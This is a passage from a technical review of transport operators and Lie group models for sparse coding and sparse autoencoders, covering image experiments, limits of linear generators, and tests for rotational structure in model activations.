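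They climb this gradient with FISTA, a standard algorithm for sparse problems. It takes the same gradient-and-shrink steps that Connor and colleagues used, but moves each step a little further in the direction of the latest change. The model recomputes the probabilities of s at each of 20 steps, then makes one small adjustment to Φ and one to W. FISTA made inference about ten times faster. Its guarantees assume a convex objective, and uncertainty about s can make this one non-convex, but Chau and colleagues found that the weights always converged well.

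They also tried using only the most probable s, which gave worse dictionaries and operators. In the two-plane example, the error is 0 at three days and 1.46 at the false minimum of 0.78 days. With a noise variance of 0.1, three days is about two million (e^14.6) times as probable, so using only the most probable value loses nothing. Early in training, though, the patterns are half-formed and fit badly everywhere. If the two errors differ by only 0.05, the better amount is just 1.6 times as probable. Averaging then splits the update 62 to 38 between the two amounts, whereas using a single value puts the whole update on one, and a gradient search may not find the better one.

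The grid is affordable only because there are two coefficients. Six would need 50⁶ points, about 16 billion, for every image.

### Digits with and without an operator

Chau and colleagues first tested their model on images made from known digits and transformations. They took one image of each digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and made 6,000 copies of each, shifted at random by up to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically. For a second set, they rotated the digits by up to 75° in either direction and shrank them to as little as half size. With ten dictionary elements and two transformation coefficients, the model recovered all ten digits and the operators for the transformations in both sets. Its code for each image had essentially one non-zero weight.

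Chau and colleagues then compared the signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions with that of plain sparse coding, using the same dictionary size and sparsity penalty for both:

| Images | Dictionary elements | With operator | Plain sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digits | 10 | 28.5 | 2.2 |
| Rotated and scaled digits | 10 | 20.5 | 2.6 |
| Full MNIST | 10 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Full MNIST | 100 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

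In the first row, plain sparse coding had only ten fixed patterns to represent ten digits that can each appear in 225 whole-pixel positions, so it had little chance of doing well. The operator's advantage is much smaller on real handwriting and almost disappears with 100 dictionary elements. A dictionary of that size can store several slants of each digit, while two coefficients capture only part of how handwriting varies. The last row also used a weaker sparsity penalty, so the larger dictionary may not explain the whole change. Comparing models with equal dictionary sizes also favours the operator, because W adds 256 learned columns of 784 numbers each, as many parameters as 256 extra dictionary elements. A plain dictionary with the same total number of parameters would have been a stronger baseline.

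The training images covered only rotations from −75° to 75°, yet the learned operator turned a digit through the full 360°. Chau and colleagues rightly credit the group structure built into the model. Because the entries of ω_l are whole numbers and s is an angle, every transformation the model can represent returns to its start. The model therefore didn't have to learn this from the data, only which planes turn together and how fast.

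This assumption holds for rotation but not for scaling. A digit that keeps shrinking never returns to its original size, so the scaling operator can be right only over a limited range. A character count that keeps rising never returns to its starting value either, but a model of this kind fitted to counts up to 100 would imply that some higher count is the same as 1.

### When a "1" is a squeezed "0"

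When trained on the full MNIST set, a dictionary of ten elements contained every digit except "1". The operator had learned to stretch images horizontally and to shear them. Squeezing a "0" hard from the sides makes a good "1", so the dictionary didn't need a separate element for it. When Chau and colleagues replaced the uniform prior on s with one that peaks near zero, a "1" could appear in the dictionary.

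The model's mistake, if it is one, shows that the images alone don't determine what counts as a pattern and what as a transformation. A group of transformations divides images into orbits, and images on the same orbit show the same pattern. Enlarging the group merges orbits. The group of all invertible matrices can turn any non-zero image into any other, so all non-zero images show the same pattern. If only the identity is allowed, every image is its own pattern. Between these extremes, the division depends on which transformations the model permits and how strongly its prior penalizes large ones. People separate "0" from "1" because they read them as different numbers, which is information the pixels don't contain.

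The same ambiguity applies to weekdays in a language model. We can describe them as seven patterns, each with its own dictionary element, or as one pattern in seven poses, using a single element and an operator. Both descriptions can reconstruct the activations well, so we can't choose between them based on low reconstruction error alone.

Whatever the setting of the prior, operators of the form W R(s) Wᵀ can't represent a change of contrast, because they preserve lengths within their planes. They also can't represent rotations and shifts together, because these don't commute.

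### A transformation for each element

A single operator moves everything in an image at once, but the parts of a scene often move separately. Gklezakos and Rao (2017), in *Transformational Sparse Coding*, gave each dictionary element F_k its own transformation:

I = Σ_k w_k T(x_k)F_k, with T(x) = exp(x₁G₁ + … + x₆G₆)

The six generators are fixed in advance: two shifts, rotation, scaling, and two deformations that stretch an image in one direction while squeezing it in the other. The model learns only the patterns and how much of each transformation to apply.

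The most direct version infers separate transformation amounts for each image. With 64 elements, that means inferring 384 coefficients per image on an error surface with many shallow minima. Training tended to settle on transformations close to the identity, and there were too many parameters for random restarts.

Gklezakos and Rao therefore moved the transformations into the dictionary. Each root pattern has a set of children, which are transformed copies of it. The amounts of transformation are learned once and shared by all images, so an image needs only a weight for each child. Since the amounts no longer vary, training can average the error over thousands of image patches, which smooths away many of the shallow minima. To differentiate the exponential, they estimated Culpepper and Olshausen's integral from a few randomly chosen points, and found that even one point works well.

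Once trained, the model is an ordinary sparse code whose elements are related. It represents the pose of a root pattern in a new image only by which of the root's children are active, much as different SAE latents cover successive stretches of a curve. It doesn't infer a continuous amount of transformation.

Sharing roots reduces the number of parameters. For patches of 10 × 10 pixels, a pattern of fixed length has 99 free numbers, so 64 unrelated elements have 6,336. Eight roots with eight children each have 8 × (99 + 8 × 6) = 1,176, because each child adds only six. The squared error for this layout was 1.89, against 1.72 for plain sparse coding, although Gklezakos and Rao describe the reconstruction quality as matching. Across the eight settings they tried, the error was between 6% and 25% higher, with slightly more elements active. It also rose when fewer roots supplied the same number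 of elements, to 1.91 with four roots and 2.13 with one. Either some features of natural images are not shifted, turned or stretched copies of each other, or training didn't find the transformations that relate them.

### Moving the code itself

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggested a third arrangement, which would extend their work by first learning a sparse dictionary and then modeling how its coefficients change during a video. The operator would act on the code, α(t) = exp(tB)α₀, and the dictionary would decode the result.

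If Φ were square and invertible, this would be the whole-pattern model in other coordinates, because exp(tA)Φα = Φ exp(tB)α when B = Φ⁻¹AΦ. But sparse dictionaries usually have more elements than the data has dimensions, so many codes decode to the same point, and finding the sparse one is a nonlinear operation.

In *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding*, Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen describe a case in which the code does move exactly. They make each dictionary element φ(g) by applying a member g of a group to one template, and they label the weights by g too, so that the image is I = Σ a(g)φ(g). Moving the image by h turns φ(g) into φ(hg), so the weight at g moves to hg and keeps its value. They prove that their inference procedure is equivariant, meaning that moving the image moves the inferred code in the same way, and demonstrate this on synthetic scenes made of shifted Gabor patches (stripes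 that fade out towards the edges). The weights jump from one element to another, so the code moves in steps whose size depends on how finely the dictionary samples the group.

To represent continuous motion, a coefficient needs an angle that can change. *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (Cadieu and Olshausen) describes an image by amplitudes and phases. A coefficient with amplitude a and phase θ is the complex number a·exp(iθ), a point in a plane. As a striped pattern drifts past, the coefficient's amplitude stays about the same and its phase advances, so the coefficient rotates. A second layer in the model learns how the phases of many coefficients shift together. After training on natural movies, units in this layer responded to the speed and direction of a moving pattern, whatever the orientation and spacing of its stripes. Chuang, Yun and colleagues (2025) presented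 a model of the primary visual cortex (V1) whose units also separate amplitude from phase.

In *Learning vector representation of local content and matrix representation of local motion*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2019) reached a similar code without building in phases. Their model, also of V1, encodes the patch around each pixel as a vector v, divides v into short sub-vectors, and multiplies each sub-vector by a matrix M(δ) when the patch moves by δ. They trained it on pairs of images with known displacements of up to 6 pixels. Many of the learned filters formed pairs of Gabor patches a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, which give the two coordinates a rotation needs. To infer a motion, the model tries every δ and picks the one whose M(δ)v best predicts the next frame.

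Gao and colleagues loosely call these matrices rotations, since they don't force them to preserve length. In the version that learns a separate matrix for each displacement, nothing requires a move of 2 pixels followed by a move of 3 to equal a move of 5, so the matrices may approximate a one-parameter group but aren't guaranteed to form one. Gao and colleagues also cite a companion model that applies the same approach to grid cells, the neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In that model, a vector represents the animal's position and a matrix represents its own movement. A review, *Representation Learning* (2019), generalises this to any system whose state is a vector and whose changes are matrices.

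### Two obstacles for non-negative codes

The codes that rotate in these models have positive and negative entries, whereas SAE latents are never negative and each is exactly zero for most inputs. A generator that acts directly on SAE latents cannot reproduce this behavior, for two reasons.

Suppose that the latents follow z(t) = exp(tB)z₀. Latent i is then the series

z_i(t) = (z₀)_i + t(Bz₀)_i + t²(B²z₀)_i/2 + …

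which converges for every t. A function of this kind is analytic, and its values on any interval, however short, fix its values everywhere. If latent i is exactly zero from t = 2 to t = 3, all its derivatives are zero at t = 2.5. Every term of its series around that point is then zero, and so the latent is zero for all t. A latent that is active near Tuesday and silent from Thursday to Saturday would break this rule. A linear flow can take a latent through zero for an instant, but can't switch it off for a while and then on again.

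This argument depends on the zeros being exact. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, let t run once round the circle, and give day k the latent

z_k(t) = ((1 + cos(t − 2πk/7))/2)³

A single 7 × 7 generator governs how all seven of these latents change, and none of them is ever negative. On Monday, the Monday latent is 1, Tuesday and Sunday are 0.53, Wednesday and Saturday are 0.06, and Thursday and Friday are about 0.0001. Rounding the smallest values down to zero would give something close to a sparse code. So a linear flow can approximate latents that switch on and off, but it leaves small activations where an SAE has none.

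The other obstacle is that the codes are non-negative. Suppose a continuous group of linear maps keeps every non-negative code non-negative, and let B be one of its generators. Start with a code in which only latent j is active, at strength 1. After a very short time t, any other latent i has the value tB_ij. This can't be negative, so B_ij ≥ 0. But the group also contains the reverse motion, for which t is negative, so B_ij ≤ 0. Hence B_ij = 0 whenever i and j differ. B is therefore diagonal, and exp(tB) multiplies each latent by its own positive factor. This can make an active latent stronger or weaker, but it can't move activity from Monday's latent to Tuesday's.

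This argument also applies to the generator from the weekday example, because it keeps only certain codes non-negative. Over one whole day, it moves every weight one place round the week, which is the kind of exchange that Shewmake and colleagues use. Running it for half a day from a code in which only Monday is active puts Monday and Tuesday at 0.64 each, but Wednesday and Sunday at −0.23 and Friday at −0.14. Exchanging weights keeps all codes non-negative, but no continuous path of such exchanges leads from one arrangement to the next.

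If the motion doesn't have to run in reverse, B can have positive entries off the diagonal. For example, a generator can pass activity steadily from each day to the next, but this also spreads the activity across days. Starting from Monday alone, only 22% of the activity is on Thursday after three days, and the rest is spread over the other six days. Running the generator backwards to undo this spreading can produce negative values.

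### Ways around the obstacles

Signed or complex codes avoid both problems, as the models of V1 show. An SAE of this type would group its latents in pairs and apply the sparsity penalty to the length of each pair instead of to each number. A pair could then be active or inactive as a whole, and an active pair could rotate. Non-negative latents can hold the same information by splitting each signed number into a positive and a negative part, but the operator then has to act on the difference between the parts.

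The generator can also depend on the code's position, so that dz/dt = B(z)z. Different matrices can then apply over different stretches of the curve, and each can activate the latents used in the next stretch. Moving by s and then by t is still the same as moving by s + t, provided that B depends only on z. But the explanation becomes less economical. With a separate matrix for each stretch, there may be as many matrices as days, and the operator becomes hard to distinguish from a stored table of pairs.

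The simplest solution is to apply the operator to the decoded activation rather than to the latents. As the activation moves round a circle, the weighted sum inside each latent's ReLU rises and falls smoothly through zero, so the latent switches on and off. For example, a latent whose weights point towards Tuesday on the weekday circle is active on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and zero on the other four days. The activations follow a linear equation, but the latents computed from them do not. Lie Group Sparse Coding already works this way, since its weights are non-negative and its operator acts on Φα.

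Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this arrangement to neural networks that process images. They trained an SAE to give the same latents for an image and its rotated copies, and always to reconstruct the activation of the unrotated image. Separately, they learned a matrix M such that Mᵖ maps this activation to that of the image rotated by p quarter turns. They measured how much of the variance in the rotated images' activations M explains (R²), and compared it with a baseline that assumes rotation changes nothing. The last column is the share of the baseline's unexplained variance that M explains.

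| Network | R² with M | R² assuming no change | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

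In the two small autoencoders, a single matrix M predicts almost all of the change that a quarter turn causes in the activations. In the larger pretrained networks, the high R² values come mostly from activations that barely change, and M explains about one to two thirds of the change that does occur. Classifiers trained on the resulting SAE features were more accurate than those trained on ordinary SAE features, often despite worse reconstructions. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found useful features.

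They tested only quarter turns and flips and leave continuous groups to future work. M by itself doesn't determine a generator. A plane that turns 90° per step ends each step in the same position as one that turns 450°, although halfway through the first step they would be at 45° and 225°. The seven weekdays have the same ambiguity, because turns of 51.4° and 411.4° per day put every day in the same place.

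## Which paths a linear generator can trace

A linear generator can trace only a few kinds of curve, and its eigenvalues determine which. Some arrangements of dates or counts would therefore rule out some kinds of operator. An operator could fit other arrangements perfectly no matter what the model computes, so the fit would not be evidence about the model's computation.

### Reading the path from the eigenvalues

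Suppose that A has a full set of eigenvectors u_j with eigenvalues λ_j, and write the starting point as x₀ = Σ a_j u_j. The generator only stretches each eigenvector, so the terms move independently:

exp(tA)x₀ = Σ a_j exp(λ_j t) u_j

The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs α ± iω. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the point's coordinates are linear combinations of exp(αt)cos ωt and exp(αt)sin ωt.

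If some eigenvectors are missing, a change of coordinates still splits A into blocks of the form λI + N, called Jordan blocks. N moves each coordinate into the one above it, so Nʳ = 0 for a block of size r. Gallier (2008), in *Logarithms and Square Roots of Real Matrices*, explains this form in detail. Since λI and N commute, the exponential of a block is

exp(t(λI + N)) = exp(λt)(I + tN + t²N²/2 + … + t^(r−1)N^(r−1)/(r−1)!)

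The series has only r nonzero terms, so it is a polynomial in t. Every coordinate of every orbit is therefore a sum of terms of the form t^k exp(αt)cos ωt and t^k exp(αt)sin ωt.

| Eigenvalues of A | Path of a point | Example of A |
|---|---|---|
| ±iω | Circle or ellipse | [[0, −1], [1, 0]] |
| α ± iω | Spiral, outward if α > 0 and inward if α < 0 | [[0.1, −1], [1, 0.1]] |
| α and −α, both real | Hyperbola, or a straight ray along either eigenvector | [[1, 0], [0, −1]] |
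| 0 twice, one eigenvector missing | Straight line at constant speed | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] |
| 0 three times, two eigenvectors missing | Parabola | [[0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 0]] |

An orbit can't cross itself, because Ax gives only one direction at each point. If it returns to a point, it repeats the same loop. The figure of eight (sin t, sin 2t) passes through its centre in two directions, so no generator acting on the plane can trace it. It is, however, the projection of a four-dimensional orbit, (sin t, cos t, sin 2t, cos 2t), onto its first and third coordinates. A two-dimensional plot of a model's activations can therefore show a crossing even if the full path has none.

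Extra dimensions allow more frequencies. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, work this out for a population of N neurons that encodes an angle θ, as part of a theory of grid cells. They require each shift Δθ to have its own matrix, which must work from every starting angle. The code then has to be

g(θ) = a₀ + Σ_d (a_d sin n_dθ + b_d cos n_dθ)

with whole-number frequencies n_d. Each frequency uses up two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so there are fewer than N/2 of them. The seven smooth day latents in the previous section are a code of this kind. Their frequencies are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which take exactly seven dimensions. Narrower latents would need higher frequencies and more dimensions. With enough of both, sinusoids can approximate any smooth closed curve, so the formula is a strong prediction in two or four dimensions but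 a weak one in hundreds.

### Adding a vector as a transport operator

A matrix always leaves the origin where it is, so it seems unable to do what a steering vector does, which is to shift every point equally. The standard way round this is to append a constant 1 to each point. In these extended coordinates the generator

A = [[0, v], [0, 0]]

has v in its last column and zeros elsewhere. Its square is zero, so exp(tA) = I + tA, and this operator takes (x, 1) to (x + tv, 1). A matrix with a power equal to zero is called nilpotent. *Group Representational Position Encoding* uses a nilpotent generator to reproduce ALiBi, a method that lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

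Steering by addition is therefore already a transport operator, the one with L = 0 in the more general flow that Gallier describes:

dx/dt = Lx + v, with generator [[L, v], [0, 0]]

With L = J and v = −Jc, the flow rotates the plane about the point c. For a circle of weekdays centred at (5, 2), for example, v = (2, −5). The first section's rotation worked only for circles centred at the origin, and the extra coordinate removes that restriction. If v also has a component in a direction that L maps to zero, the point traces a helix.

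*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) moves activations along dx/dt = v(x, t, c), where v is a velocity computed by a trained network and c describes the desired concept. It treats earlier steering methods as special cases of this flow. A constant velocity gives an ordinary steering vector, and a velocity of Lx plus a constant vector gives a transport operator. If the velocity depends on t, a move of 2 followed by a move of 3 may differ from a single move of 5.

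### Why commuting transformations turn planes

Lie Group Sparse Coding, described in the previous section, rotates coordinates within planes at whole-number rates. That form comes from *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (Cohen and Welling, 2014), which considers groups that are commutative and compact. In a compact group, the set of transformations is closed and bounded, so repeating a transformation can never send a point off to infinity.

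If the group is compact, circles are the only paths in the table that remain possible. An eigenvalue with a nonzero real part α makes exp(αt) grow without bound in one direction of time, and a generator with too few eigenvectors to form a basis introduces powers of t, which also grow. The eigenvalues can therefore only be zeros and pairs ±iω. In suitable coordinates, each pair rotates a plane without changing lengths. Cohen and Welling assume such coordinates.

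Commutativity makes all the transformations use the same planes. If AB = BA and Au = λu, then

A(Bu) = B(Au) = λBu

so B sends an eigenvector of A to another vector with the same eigenvalue. It follows that A and B have a common set of eigenvectors, and their planes match. Every transformation in the group is then W R Wᵀ, where W is fixed and R consists of 2 × 2 rotation blocks. In D dimensions there are up to D/2 blocks, each with its own angle. Two angles that both wrap round at 360° describe the surface of a doughnut, and any number of them describe a torus.

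A single generator turns all the planes together, rotating plane j by ω_j s, where s is the same for every plane. With rates 2 and 3, both planes are back at the start when s = 2π. With rates 1 and 2π, they never return together, and the path winds around the torus, coming arbitrarily close to every point. Such a path isn't a closed set, so a one-parameter group is compact only if its rates are in ratios of whole numbers. A suitable unit of s then makes the rates themselves whole numbers.

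The discrete Fourier transform is the special case in which the group shifts a signal around a loop. The columns of W are then sampled sines and cosines, and a shift by s advances the phase at frequency j by js.

The result also implies that the distance from the centre in each plane stays fixed along an orbit, as does ω_jθ_k − ω_kθ_j, where θ_j and θ_k are the point's angles in two planes. If one plane turns once a week and another twice, θ₂ − 2θ₁ is the same on all seven days. This is easy to check in a model's activations, though Cohen and Welling warn that the angle is unreliable in a plane where the data have little energy.

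### Rotations that don't commute, and the Klein bottle

These assumptions exclude reflections, rotations of three-dimensional objects, and changes that never repeat, according to Chau and colleagues in *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding*.

The order of such rotations matters more for larger turns. Rotating an object 30° about the x-axis and then 30° about the y-axis leaves it 15.4° away from the orientation that the opposite order produces. For turns of 10° the gap is 1.7°, and for turns of 1° it is 0.017°. Because the gap shrinks with the square of the angle, a method that learns from tiny changes can treat three-dimensional rotations as if they commuted, and will go wrong only when it chains them into large ones. The rotation that separates the two final orientations is mostly about the z-axis, so two generators that don't commute can produce motion in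 a third direction that neither of them contains.

Such groups also need larger blocks. For example, no choice of axes splits the rotations of three-dimensional space into separate planes, because together they mix all three coordinates. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) covers such groups and proves that if a group leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, their learned embeddings are built from the entries of the group's smallest blocks, its irreducible representations. One of its examples is the set of major and minor chords. Inversion and transposition don't commute on these chords, because inverting a chord and then transposing it up two semitones is the same as transposing it down two and then inverting it.

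No linear generator can trace a path that destroys content, whether or not the group commutes. The inverse of exp(tA) is always exp(−tA), so two different points can never merge. But when a picture slides out of the frame and the part that leaves is lost, pictures that differ only in that part become identical. An operator can shrink content towards zero but cannot remove it entirely.

Culpepper and Olshausen found a different limit. Their generators recovered the sphere and the torus from pairs of nearby points, but not the Klein bottle, a closed surface that resembles a torus except that a full trip in one coordinate, u, reverses the other, v. A flow that increases u can be defined consistently over the whole surface, but one that increases v can't, because after one trip in u the same motion decreases v. Two flows that moved every point in independent directions would give the surface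 a consistent handedness, which the Klein bottle lacks. Their model could still interpolate between points by piecing the surface together from local approximations.

### A test with inner products

Rotation leaves a mark that we can look for without fitting an operator. If A is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of exp(sA) is exp(−sA). The inner product of two points on the orbit is then

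x(s)·x(t) = x₀ᵀ exp(−sA) exp(tA) x₀ = x₀ᵀ exp((t − s)A) x₀

When the generator is skew-symmetric, the inner product of the points at times t and s on an orbit depends only on the difference t − s. If the orbit has radius r_j and angular speed ω_j in plane j, the inner product is Σ r_j² cos ω_j(t − s), plus a constant for the part that doesn't move. *Group Representational Position Encoding* uses the same identity to make attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are rather than on their positions in the text.

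The table of all these inner products is the Gram matrix. For equally spaced points on such an orbit, each diagonal of this matrix is constant. On the weekday circle, neighbouring days have inner product 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90. Conversely, if every diagonal is constant, the list from the first point to the second-last has the same Gram matrix as the list from the second to the last, so some length-preserving matrix turns one list into the other.

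A spiral that expands equally in all directions fails the test because its points have different lengths, but it passes once we scale each point to length 1. The ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) has the linear generator [[0, −2], [0.5, 0]], but it also fails because its distance from the centre varies between 1 and 2. It passes only after we halve the first coordinate. A path that fails therefore can't come from a rotation under the inner product we chose, but some other linear flow may still fit it.

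A model could also pass the test without ever rotating anything, by learning such a geometry from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry governs the geometry of word embeddings.

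### Counts that blur as they grow

Now take a count whose representation gets coarser as it rises, as Gurnee and colleagues report for characters in a line. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarity of counts m and n is

exp(−(ln m − ln n)²/0.08)

| Counts | Difference | Ratio | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 50 and 60 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
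| 50 and 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.002 |

Three pairs of counts have the same difference but very different similarities, so no rotation that advances steadily with the count can produce those similarities. The pairs with the same ratio have matching similarities. If we use τ = ln n as the parameter, similarity depends only on the difference in τ, and the test succeeds.

With this operator, increasing τ by a fixed amount multiplies the count by a fixed factor, so an increase of 0.69 takes 10 to 20 but 100 to 200. Adding 10 takes an increase of 0.69 when the count is 10 but only 0.095 when it is 100. A transformer that used this operator for addition would have to compute the increase from the current count, and a single setting of the coefficient would no longer add ten to every count.

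A generator that isn't skew-symmetric can also make the representation coarser at high counts while the operator still adds. If the fast planes shrink as they turn, only the slow ones remain at high counts. But moving backwards has to undo the shrinking, which also magnifies any noise. A plane that shrinks by 2% per character has 0.13 of its original radius after 100 characters, so moving back 100 characters magnifies the plane and its noise about 7.5 times. We can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the components for fine detail fade as the count rises.

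### Fits that can't fail

A more direct approach is to fit a matrix S that maps each month's average activation to the next month's. Researchers in fluid mechanics do the same with successive snapshots of a flow and call it dynamic mode decomposition. They fit one matrix to all the steps and then compute its eigenvalues. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) puts the inputs in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, and computes the fit as S = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X.

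A matrix can map every input exactly to its target whenever each linear combination of inputs that cancels to zero also cancels in the targets. Linearly independent inputs have no such combinations, so an exact fit always exists, even if the process behind the data is nonlinear. The averages for the twelve months, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, will almost always be independent. We could therefore put the months in alphabetical order, or replace them with twelve unrelated words, and still get zero error.

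Researchers often subtract the overall mean first, which makes the result look even more convincing. Let z₁ to z₇ be seven weekday averages after centring, so that they add up to zero, and suppose that they span six dimensions. The first six are independent, so exactly one matrix on this space sends z₁ to z₂, z₂ to z₃, and so on up to z₇. The last day follows automatically:

S z₇ = −S(z₁ + … + z₆) = −(z₂ + … + z₇) = z₁

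Applying S seven times returns every day to its start, although nothing required it to. Its eigenvalues are therefore the seventh roots of 1, apart from 1 itself, and correspond to rotations of 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3° a day in three planes. Seven random vectors give exactly the same eigenvalues. Seenivasaharagavan, Korda and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Subtraction and Mode Selection in Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, point out that in such a case the spectrum depends only on the number of snapshots, not on their contents. They show that this can't happen when an exact linear rule generates the data and there are enough snapshots for its dimension, so such a spectrum can indicate too little data.

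We can't add more days to the week, but we can use fewer dimensions. In k dimensions, the seven steps give 6k independent equations and S has k² entries, so k(6 − k) equations are left to test the fit. This leaves eight equations in a plane and none in six dimensions. In a plane, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday already determine S, so we can test it by using it to predict the other four days.

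The Gram matrix can still be informative in six dimensions, but not when the seven vectors have equal length and are all at the same angle to each other, because its diagonals are then constant whatever order the vectors are in. Standardising the seven centred averages to equal variance in every direction always produces this arrangement. The useful evidence is that similarity, measured in the model's own inner product, changes with the interval between days, and that shuffling the days destroys the pattern.

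### Twelve months and no half month

A linear map S that takes each month exactly to the next doesn't guarantee a continuous path between them. A flow requires a logarithm of S, a real matrix A with exp(A) = S. No such matrix exists when the twelve centred months span eleven dimensions.

The eigenvalues of S are now the twelfth roots of 1, again without 1 itself. Ten of them form five conjugate pairs, and the other is −1, whose eigenvector, January − February + March − … − December, changes sign with each step. Each pair multiplies to 1, so det S = −1. But the determinant of exp(A) is exp(trace A), which is positive for every real A, so no real A satisfies exp(A) = S. No real matrix can represent a half-month step either, because applying it twice would have to give S, and the square of a real matrix can't have a negative determinant.

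A real matrix has a real logarithm if and only if it is invertible and each kind of Jordan block with a negative eigenvalue occurs an even number of times. Gallier proves this theorem and traces it to a 1966 paper by Culver. When the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, the second condition only requires each negative eigenvalue to appear an even number of times. *A multiple coupon collection process and its Markov embedding structure* (2024) uses this version for a similar problem in probability, deciding whether a process observed in discrete steps could be running in continuous time.

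The seven days of the week don't have this problem because −1 isn't a seventh root of 1. The twelve months avoid it if they occupy only a few planes and have no component that alternates from month to month. Otherwise the flow needs an extra dimension, so that the alternating component can rotate through a half turn instead of jumping from 1 to −1. An activation space has spare dimensions, but all twelve months have a coordinate of zero in the added one, so we can't tell from their averages whether the model uses it.

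### What happens between the steps

A matrix that has a logarithm usually has more than one, because each plane can make extra full turns between steps, as in the weekday example. Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016) call this "system aliasing" in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification*. A real matrix has only one real logarithm if all its eigenvalues are positive real numbers and no Jordan block repeats. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) uses this condition to recover generators from evenly spaced data, but no rotation meets it.

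The usual choice is the principal logarithm, which assumes that every plane turns by less than 180° per step. Yue and colleagues show that this finds the true generator if the samples are close enough together, with at least two for each turn of the fastest plane. If the samples are further apart, limiting the generator's size leaves a finite number of candidates, and one can choose the one with the fewest non-zero entries. This choice makes sense for their example of a gene network, where each gene may affect only a few others. It is harder to justify for activations, because a generator that turns a single plane can have non-zero entries everywhere if the plane is tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

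A complete path determines the generator A only on the subspace the path spans. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear ODE Systems with Hidden Confounders* (2024) uses the result that one trajectory determines A if and only if it isn't confined to a smaller subspace. A circle of weekdays in 4,096 dimensions fixes what A does to two directions and leaves its effect on the other 4,094 undetermined. Two operators could therefore fit the same circle perfectly but act quite differently on the rest of the activation.

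Data from between the steps would reduce the ambiguity along the path, if the model represents anything there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activations on the arcs between weekdays reflect movement round the ring or a shift caused by the surrounding text. For dates, finer steps are easy to find, and using the 365 calendar days instead of the twelve months raises the limit on distinguishable rates from fewer than six turns a year to up to 182.

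## Experiments on images: known transformations and natural movies

Researchers have tested these algorithms on pictures they shifted or rotated themselves and on films of real scenes. Because they knew how the pictures had been transformed, they could compare the learned generator with the correct one. Nobody knows the correct generators for the films, or even whether a small set of them exists. Recovering a known generator shows that an algorithm can find a group when one exists. Tests on film usually measure how closely a model reproduces the next frame, which it can do well even if the changes in the scene don't form a group.

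### Recovering a single generator

The simplest case is a shift in one dimension. Rao and Ruderman used rows of 20 pixels with random brightnesses and moved each row half a pixel to the left or right. Whatever left one end re-entered at the other. To get brightness values between pixels, they treated each row as a sum of smooth waves. The derivative of this interpolation formula gave them the correct generator, a 20 × 20 matrix.

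After 50,000 pairs, the learned matrix matched the correct one well, apart from its overall scale. Each row had the same pattern of weights as the row above, shifted by one pixel. The matrix should have this structure because a shift affects all pixels in the same way, but the learning rule didn't require it.

Rao and Ruderman then used the learned generator to estimate large shifts, starting the search from several values. They list nine shifts of up to 27 pixels, and every estimate is within 0.03 pixels of the true value. (A row that wraps round after 20 pixels looks the same after a shift of 27 as after a shift of 7, so the images alone can't have settled that the answer was 27.)

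Images with a lot of fine detail tended to show artefacts after a shift. The first-order formula used in training may be partly responsible. A half-pixel shift changes the phase of the lowest-frequency wave by only 9°, but it changes the phase of the highest-frequency wave by 81°, which is far too much for that formula to be accurate.

They also learned generators for small square images rotated by 0.2 radians (11.5°). The generator for 5 × 5 images could then rotate an image by up to 180° in either direction, about 16 times as far as in training, with minor artefacts near the edges. According to Miao and Rao, however, these experiments assumed that the amount of change in each training pair was known, so only the generators had to be learned.

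### Six changes at once

In their experiment with six kinds of change, Miao and Rao did not tell the algorithm the amount of each change. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of random 6 × 6 images, with changes of less than a pixel and some added noise. The algorithm recovered all six generators, helped by its assumption that they were perpendicular, which happened to be true of these six.

Because the images were random, the generators can't depend on what the pictures show. Miao and Rao also checked whether generators learned from tiny changes could measure large ones:

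| Change | True amount | Estimate with correct generator | Estimate with learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (pixels) | 2 | 2.001 | 2.002 |
| Shift (pixels) | 3.14 | 3.140 | 3.142 |
| Rotation (radians) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Rotation (radians) | 1.41 | 1.406 | 1.392 |
| Scaling | 2 | 2.001 | 2.041 |
| Scaling | 1.83 | 1.832 | 1.850 |

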